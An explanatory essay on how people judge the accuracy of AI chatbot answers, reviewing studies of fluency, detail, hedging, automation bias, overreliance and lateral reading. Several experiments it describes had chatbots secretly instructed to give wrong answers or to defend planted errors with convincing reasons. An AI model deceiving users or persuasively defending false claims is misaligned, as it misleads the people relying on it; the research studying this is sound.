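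Judging a claim's accuracy on first reading seems to help. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh found that people who rated the accuracy of statements when they first saw them were later less swayed by seeing them repeated. But this worked only when people had the relevant knowledge, which someone reading an AI answer about an unfamiliar subject lacks.

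### When ease is a good guide

Trusting a statement because it is easy to process is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' rule to argue that ease is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. People process statements more easily when they have met them before, so if most of the statements they meet are true, an easy statement is more likely to be true.

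Suppose a quiz has 100 true statements and 100 false ones, and a player has already seen 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. (The numbers are invented.) Of the 50 statements that feel familiar, 40 are true. If the player believes all 50, they will be right about 80% of them, compared with about 50% if they guess.

People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on statements that tended to be false when they were easy to read. Afterwards, participants were less inclined to believe easily read statements. This also carried over to repeated statements, although the training had varied only the colour contrast. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast on judgments of truth* (2016), Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello varied colour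 and repetition together and did not find this transfer. They also found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to unlearn.

The disagreement matters for AI answers, which can be easy to read because the claim is familiar or because the prose is good. Familiarity is probably still a somewhat useful sign of accuracy, because models are most reliable on facts that appear often in their training text, and readers are likely to have met many of those facts too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the quality of the prose. If readers can't tell which of the two makes an answer feel easy, they will give good prose some of the trust that familiar facts deserve. Chatbot users rarely get the kind of training that Unkelbach's participants did.

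### Writing like an expert

Magnus argues that the usual link between writing like an expert and knowing the subject does not hold for chatbots, because a model can produce an expert's style whether or not the content is right. He quotes Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who describe clear, textbook-like answers with errors that are "obvious to an expert but easy to miss for anyone else".

Part of this argument is outdated. Magnus says that a chatbot has no real model of the subjects it writes about. That is hard to believe of systems like the one OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* mentions that result. But Magnus's conclusion about style holds however much a model knows, as long as its right and wrong answers read alike.

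Communication scientists at Radboud University tested how much a chatbot's style matters to readers who know the subject. They used conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* and chose participants who had passed a quiz on it. The chatbot wrote either fluently or curtly, and its answers were either correct or contained errors. According to the university, people rated the fluent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers.

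This comparison changes both style and accuracy, so equal ratings don't mean that readers missed the errors. They may have marked the chatbot down for its mistakes and up for its prose. The university attributes the result to fluent language, which fits that explanation. If so, good writing made up for wrong answers in readers' opinion of the chatbot, even though they knew the subject. The ratings don't show whether they believed the individual errors.

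People may also rely more on style when the material is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They also often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from the denser material.

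A chatbot's manner may also affect how readily people accept its errors, though not always in the same direction. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, while *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that politeness made people less susceptible to errors.

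### Detail and length

Detail is a reasonable cue when it comes from a witness, because someone who remembers exactly what a customer bought was probably paying attention. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Bell and Loftus found that details in a witness's testimony could influence mock jurors' judgements of guilt even when those details had little to do with the crime.

A language model can produce a detail without having observed anything. The invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper made the summary feel checked, but a model can generate "27%" as easily as "somewhat". Detail also gives an answer more ways to be wrong. If each of five details has an independent 97% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 86% of the time. A vaguer answer would more often be entirely true but would probably look less well informed.

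Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers can learn from the explanation that comes with an answer. They compared readers' confidence in the answer with the model's, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Users don't normally see this probability. To measure readers' confidence, the researchers showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

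In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each judged 40 answers. Some judged answers to multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and others judged answers to trivia questions. The researchers measured discernment with the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

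| Model | Questions | Area for the model's confidence | Area for readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only a little better than chance. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the readers' area under the ROC curve of 0.59 is equivalent to a *d′* of about 0.3, and the models' areas to a *d′* of about 1. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers got little of that information from the text.

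The multiple-choice participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who trusted these answers as much as they would trust a current model's was bound to be overconfident, so the study is a poor guide to how far people overestimate today's systems. The choice of questions is harder to blame for the participants' low discernment, which depends on whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones, not on how much they trusted the model overall.

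Participants in the multiple-choice groups also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, and reading the explanation was not enough for them to correct the model.

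A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average area under the curve, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference between them.

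### Hedged and confident wording

People have good reason to pay attention to how confident others sound, partly because anyone who knows that confident errors damage credibility has a reason to sound certain only when they are. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that mock jurors generally preferred a confident witness to a hesitant one. But after both witnesses had made an error, the jurors found the one who had been unsure about that point more credible.

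Magnus thinks that nothing similar applies to chatbots. In his view, wording that would express timidity or confidence in a human author is only a setting in the system, independent of the claim. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues made the wording independent in this way by telling the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability the model had given to its answer. With all three models, readers' confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure".

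One of the questions was which quantity two carts have in common immediately after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, since the carts are moving together. When the researchers told it to sound sure and be brief, it explained that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is wrong. Momentum is conserved, and the moving cart slows down. When they told it to sound unsure and write at length, it suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which can't happen if they are stuck together. The answer was right in both cases, but the explanation gave readers a false reason to believe it in the first case and to doubt it in the second. Only a reader who knew some mechanics could have noticed either error.

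Hedges are useful when a wrong answer is more likely to be hedged than a right one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and that it hedges on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. A hedged answer then has about a 36% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one about 6%. If the model instead hedges on a tenth of both, the chance is 10% whether or not the answer is hedged. A reader can't tell from one answer which kind of model wrote it.

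Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant had used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The matched wording also did not make people's own answers more accurate. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to find a better one.

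In an earlier experiment, reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so readers may miss a hedge worded in the usual style of a reference work.

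In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that language models of that period seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models were wrong in an average of 47% of the answers they gave confidently. The researchers also found a bias against uncertain wording in the human ratings that developers use in post-training, which may be part of the cause.

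The strongest hedge is to decline to answer, and current models differ greatly in how often they do so. When they lacked the right answer in Artificial Analysis's specialist test, Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gave a wrong one, while Claude Fable 5.2 gave one more than half the time. Willingness to answer is therefore a much better sign of accuracy in Gemini than in Claude. Magnus is right that a chatbot's confident tone needn't mean anything, but developers can make it informative, and to some extent they have.

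### Asking whether the claim is plausible

A reader can also set the style aside and ask whether the claim makes sense. Magnus thinks an absurd claim is a good reason to reject a chatbot's answer, but he does not think plausibility is a good reason to accept one. Plausibility can be a good reason to believe a person, at least when little is at stake, because a sincere person who is guessing will usually say so. Even his own rough drafts, Magnus notes, make clear which parts are fact and which are speculation, but a chatbot's draft may present both in the same way.

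Checking whether an answer sounds plausible can miss a model's errors, because its wrong answers tend to be things that could have been true. Anyone would reject a birthday on 31 February, but a wrong birthday on 3 July sounds as likely as the real one. The check can also lead readers to reject true statements. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, but many people would take that for a mistake.

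Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether people can detect errors that aren't absurd. They had 419 people rate the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with minor errors and answers with major errors. On average, participants rated the genuine answers most accurate, those with minor errors lower and those with major errors lowest, so an answer's content seems to help people judge its accuracy somewhat more than Magnus allows.

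However, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write these errors on purpose, and their example of a major error is alarmist as well as false. Readers may have reacted partly to the alarmist tone, which an accidental error wouldn't have. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models made the errors themselves and gave explanations in an ordinary style, and readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The questions there were also harder, so both results can be correct. Plausibility helps people judge an answer only when they know something about the subject.

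The same difference may explain why warnings worked better in one study than in another. Some participants in *Fakes of Varying Shades* saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. It lowered their ratings of answers with minor or major errors but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine answers, so it helped them tell the two apart rather than just making them less trusting overall. The warnings about AI that Spearing and colleagues tested did much less to protect people from a misleading article about economics. Perhaps a warning prompts readers to use knowledge they already have, in which case it will help more with a question about everyday matters than with one about tax policy.

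### Noticing contradictions

Readers can catch some errors without outside knowledge, because the answer contradicts itself. Psychologists who study reading have long tested whether people notice such errors by inserting inconsistencies into a text. An inconsistency is internal if two parts of the text contradict each other, and external if the text contradicts what readers already know. Flores Cruz (2026) used this method with AI-generated explanatory passages in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a dissertation at the University of Central Florida.

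In the first experiment, participants read passages labelled as written by a human or an AI, or passages with no named author. The label did not significantly affect how many inconsistencies they caught, their sensitivity or their response bias. Knowing that a machine wrote a text evidently doesn't make people read it much more critically. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory predicted who found the errors. A reader has to remember the first statement to notice that a later one contradicts it, which is presumably harder in a long answer.

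The second experiment presented the words at 100, 300 or 600 per minute, while people normally read silently at about 240. Participants at the slowest speed caught significantly more inconsistencies than those at the fastest, and Flores Cruz concludes that slow presentation helps people detect them. But the slow readers were also more inclined to report inconsistencies in general, and their sensitivity was not significantly different, so they seem to have raised more false alarms too. Advice to read an AI answer slowly may therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct statements.

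Taken together, these experiments suggest that what reading alone can catch depends on what the reader would have to know:

| Error in the answer | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two different dates for the same event | Attention and a memory of the earlier statement |
| Absurd claim | Microscopic bees that power computers | Common knowledge |
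| Error in a familiar field | The claim that velocity is conserved in collisions | Knowledge of the field, and the habit of using it while reading |
| Wrong isolated fact | A birthday on the wrong date | The fact itself |
| Overclaim | A correlation reported as a cause | The original source |
| Outdated or misplaced rule | A rule from one UK nation given for all four | The current rule for the right place |

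A reader who already has what is needed to catch the last three kinds of error has little need to ask the chatbot. Illingworth and Full Fact also still found these errors in recent models. As models make fewer absurd mistakes, the remaining errors are likely to be ones that careful reading can't find.

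## Why people accept an answer without checking it

People often don't look claims up, even though doing so can expose errors that careful reading can't. Psychologists were studying the reasons long before chatbots, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

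Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

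Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet students with the aid overestimated its error rate, guessing on average that 18% of its instructions were wrong when the true figure was 6%.

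The aid still improved their overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. These totals don't show that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right but made about six more mistakes when it was silent or wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed much of what it found to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention and as they come to trust it. In the simulator, checking a gauge meant looking away from the target, and the aid was usually right. Skitka also found that students made more errors of both kinds if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map.

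Experts show the bias too, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. Expertise helps people interpret the evidence, but only if they look at it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. AI support raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, a similar mix of benefit and harm to that in the simulator.

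A second person may not help much. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, and people often make less effort when they share a task. Adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did telling students they must verify them. A lesson about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, though this result suggests that they can sometimes reduce it.

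### From alarms to answers

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot's answer usually includes an argument for believing it. That argument can persuade readers even when it doesn't help them judge the answer, as longer explanations did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The evidence against the answer may also be in a document the reader has never seen, whereas a pilot can often check an alarm against a nearby gauge.

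Omissions are also harder to notice. A chatbot that describes a medicine but leaves out a dangerous interaction makes the same kind of mistake as the aid that failed to announce an event. The students could have seen the gauge in the red, but the chatbot's reader has only an answer that looks complete.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

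In Study 1a, with 314 participants, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined only 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using wrong answers saved from the model. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

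Study 2 also measured how confident people were in their answers, from 0 to 100. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. The share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Roughly half of that increase matches the fall in "I don't know" responses, and half matches the fall in correct answers. The advice therefore led some people away from answers they would have got right.

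Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards what the adviser says. Few participants in this study had a firm opinion about a cartoon turtle, which may be why they moved further.

In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In Study 3, they received a reminder of this before every question. Study 4 kept the reminders and also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

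| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without and with AI | Correct answers, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| 3: advice on request, with reminders | No | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| 3: advice on request, with reminders | Yes | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |
| 4: advice shown unasked | No | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |
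| 4: advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three studies. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, payment also made them ask about fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). But even when paid, people with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Payment had no significant effect on how often people said it in Study 2, and raised the rate among people with AI by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know", but none of the three studies supported this.

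Payment may have done so little because people with AI had few doubts about their answers. With equal gains and losses, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI who were paid for accuracy in Study 2 rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so by their own estimate they should have answered, but only 17% of their responses were correct. Based on these percentages, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for a person without it.

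Study 4 shows that advice can affect people who didn't seek it. Search engines now often place an AI summary above the results, so people who haven't decided to consult an AI still see an answer before they have thought about whether they know it themselves.

These experiments can't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. All six questions were of one unusual type, and Marcoccia and colleagues selected them because the model got them wrong. When they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, the answers were often correct. All three models failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo, but the models' answers were a scooter, a different Toyota, and no car at all. The payments were also small, and the researchers did not record whether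 anyone looked up an answer elsewhere.

### Right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

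In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the advice was wrong.

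Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over part of a task while still thinking about the whole, as people do with a calculator. But their main measure doesn't always separate the two. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach unaided, and participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some participants may have thought about a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then seen the same answer from the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 79.8% who followed wrong advice.

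The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered overall accuracy but did not clearly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. They also rejected less of the right advice, about 8% compared with 12%. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, with a *d′* (the signal detection measure of this ability) of about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group.

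Marcoccia and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from payment, probably in part because thinking harder helps less with their questions than with puzzles. It won't reveal, for example, the colour of a turtle in a film one has never seen. In their Studies 3 and 4, payment did not help people without AI answer more questions correctly. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with payment and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles they tackled without the chatbot, compared with 42% in the control group, though the feedback may also have contributed to the improvement. Motivation seems to help people catch an error mainly when they already have the means to catch it.

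### When it makes sense to accept an answer

It is reasonable to follow an adviser who is usually right, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Whether following advice is sensible depends on what people have reason to expect beforehand, so an experiment with deliberately bad advice can make sensible people look foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their own results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and many of them had probably used chatbots that were usually right.

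The results of the first puzzle experiment can be used to estimate how good a chatbot must be before access to it helps. If it is right with probability *p*, and people treat its advice as they did in the experiment, then

expected accuracy = 71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*).

People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Expected accuracy with a chatbot equals that when the chatbot is right about 36% of the time, and rises to about 67% when the chatbot is right 90% of the time. People would therefore be better off with access to any reasonably good chatbot, even if they were as uncritical as these participants.

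But a person who has an answer can also check it before using it. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers is wrong, that a check catches a share *q* of the errors, and that acting on an error costs *L*. If a check costs *k*, it is worthwhile on average when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *k*.

For example, suppose that a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. (These numbers are invented, and the check never rejects a right answer.) The cost of an error can also be measured in time:

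| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 unchecked answers | Cost of an error above which checking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | about 31 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | about 2 hours |
| 1% | 10 | about 10 hours |

Someone might get 60% of a set of questions right alone and have a chatbot that gets 95% right. Over 1,000 questions, accepting every chatbot answer would reduce their errors from 400 to 50. If each error wastes 20 minutes, checking every answer would take about 83 hours and save about 13. Not checking is then the better policy on average, even though the person will act on all 50 errors.

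The policy stops making sense when one of the 50 errors could be a dangerous dose of a medicine. A wrong dose usually reads like a right one, so readers can't rely on the answer to look suspicious. They have to decide whether to check based on the question, considering how bad a mistake would be and how often the system gets such questions wrong. Making checks easier, for instance with a tool built into the chatbot, also makes more of them worthwhile.

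As models improve, people can reasonably check fewer answers, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. This is fine as long as the total harm falls. But the person who saves time by not checking isn't always the one harmed by the mistake. If a reporter skips a check to save five minutes, a person misquoted in the article may lose much more.

This reasoning excuses some of the behaviour in the experiments better than the rest. Skitka's students could check an instruction with a glance. Each glance took their eyes off the target, but it is still hard to argue that the effort saved was worth following nearly four of the six wrong instructions. In the film quiz, people who weren't paid for accuracy lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so they had little reason to decline to answer, though their high confidence is harder to excuse. Those who were paid for accuracy had a reason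 to decline but expected too much of the advice.

### Learning from errors that people can see

People can't properly judge whether checking is worth the effort without some idea of how often the system is wrong. They get this partly from the mistakes they notice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how 577 Americans responded to such mistakes. Participants watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. It failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

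People bid less after seeing more failures, with an average bid of 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Under the rules, the best bid was the amount a person expected to win on average. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, the best bids would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids fell by 6 cents, while the best bids fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because people had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Still, people can also rely on a tool too little, as those who had seen only one failure seem to have done.

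The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, since they are more surprising. But average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI somewhat more. Perhaps people noticed that these failures were odd but didn't think this made the tool much less useful.

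People in this experiment could see every failure, but chatbot users may never discover most of the errors in the answers they get. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a user notices two. The error rate then appears to be 2% when it is really 10%. In the earlier example, where a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, this user would check only when a mistake could waste more than about five hours, even though checking is worthwhile above about one hour. Even someone who reasons carefully about when to check can check too little, because undetected errors make the chatbot look more reliable than it is.

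### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

When the wording of an answer doesn't reveal an error, the way a person uses the answer may still show whether they are likely to catch it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates.

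The researchers scored each person's overreliance by how far the planted errors affected their finished work. They then used software to group similar stretches of activity and found five patterns:

| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
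| Starting the task (article and trip) | No characteristic pattern | Read the task closely before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the answer (survival ranking) | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
| Editing (article) | Moved quickly through the page and pasted long passages at the end | Made small changes at specific points |
| Hesitating (survival ranking) | Paused and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No characteristic pattern |

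The participants' accounts are consistent with this. One person with low overreliance asked what conditions were like on the moon and how each item could be used, then made the ranking without further help. Some people with high overreliance asked for the finished ranking and copied it. The chatbot supplied much of the content in both cases, but only the first person had to consider whether its answers made sense together.

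These patterns are correlations, and some result partly from how Liu and colleagues measured overreliance. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs into a travel plan will also paste more of the planted errors, whatever they think of the text. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. The researchers also told people to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so time pressure may explain some of the copying.

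The last of the five patterns stands out because these people did doubt the answer, though the evidence comes from only about nine of them. They raised their doubts with the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its planted errors with convincing reasons. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and may correct itself when questioned. But a second answer from the same system is weak confirmation of the first, since whatever caused the original error may also affect the reply.

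## Looking the claim up elsewhere

A reader can check a chatbot's claims against other sources instead of questioning the chatbot. Professional fact-checkers treat unfamiliar websites similarly. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites: ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants could go anywhere on the internet and thought aloud as they worked. The historians and students mostly read *vertically*, staying on the page and studying it. The fact-checkers read *laterally*, opening new browser tabs to find out who was behind the page.

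One task compared articles about bullying from two organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name.

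One fact-checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article, he noticed the advice that "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a possible objection to protecting gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and most of them saw these as a reason to trust the page. Fifteen of the 25 students judged the College the more reliable source, often because of its layout.

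In another task, participants judged minimumwage.com, which argues against raising wages. According to the site, it is a project of a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
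| Share who traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to do so, among those who succeeded | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

These groups were small, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their daily work. Wineburg and McGrew had also picked websites whose main problem was who ran them, so looking up the organisation led straight to the right answer. Historians might have done better on an honest website with a subtle factual error.

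Leaving the page wasn't always enough. One historian searched for "minimum wage.com" and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She gave up and went back to the article. The fact-checkers chose which results to click more carefully. One skipped the first four because the fifth looked more useful.

### Teaching lateral reading

Students can learn the habit of looking claims up elsewhere, at least for a while. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested a course from the Digital Polarization Initiative, an American programme for colleges, on 230 students taking a civics class at a large public university. In some sections of the class, 136 students spent six sessions on lateral reading and had three online assignments. The other 94 had the usual civics lessons.

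The course taught four "moves": look for trusted work on the topic, find the original, investigate the source, and start again if the search gets stuck. Before and after the course, students rated how far they trusted four real items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant, and explained why. Students received the top mark if they had searched beyond the page and judged the item correctly.

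Before the course, 7% of all the students earned the top mark on at least one item. Afterwards, 61% of the trained students did. They averaged 1.07 top marks out of four, compared with 0.03 for the untrained students. They did best on items about fake news, where 44% earned the top mark, and worst on material from campaign or industry groups, where 14% did.

The course clearly changed what students did, but it is less clear how much it improved their judgment. Students could not get the top mark if they judged an item correctly without searching, or if they searched but didn't mention it. The trained students had also just learned how to describe a search. The final test came only a few weeks after the lessons, so the habit may have faded later. Nearly four in ten of the trained students never earned the top mark.

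Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing whether people check claims. Before the course, students said they used these strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any used them on the test. Brodsky and colleagues also cite an earlier pilot study by McGrew and colleagues that found modest gains from a much shorter course.

### From the website to the single claim

Wineburg and McGrew's participants and the students in the civics class judged pages that people had written. An organisation's motives can affect everything it publishes, so once a fact-checker knows that lobbyists run minimumwage.com, every article on the site becomes suspect. An AI answer has no author to investigate and can mix correct and incorrect sentences, so the reader has to look up individual claims.

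Of the four moves, "investigate the source" is therefore the least useful on the answer itself, though it becomes useful again for any page the reader finds while checking. "Find the original" and "look for trusted work" still apply. Adapted to an AI answer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Pick the claims that matter. Few people can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained something worth checking. The best candidates are claims that would change what the reader does if they were wrong, especially figures, quotations and references.
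2. Find the original source without the chatbot's help. The reader can type a title into a library catalogue, a court database or a search engine. If the answer names no source, the reader can look for reliable work on the same question.
3. Check that the source exists.
4. Check that it says this. The reader has to find the relevant passage and see which people, place and date it applies to.
5. Look for disagreement. It helps to search for the question rather than for the chatbot's answer, and to see whether a later or better source contradicts it.

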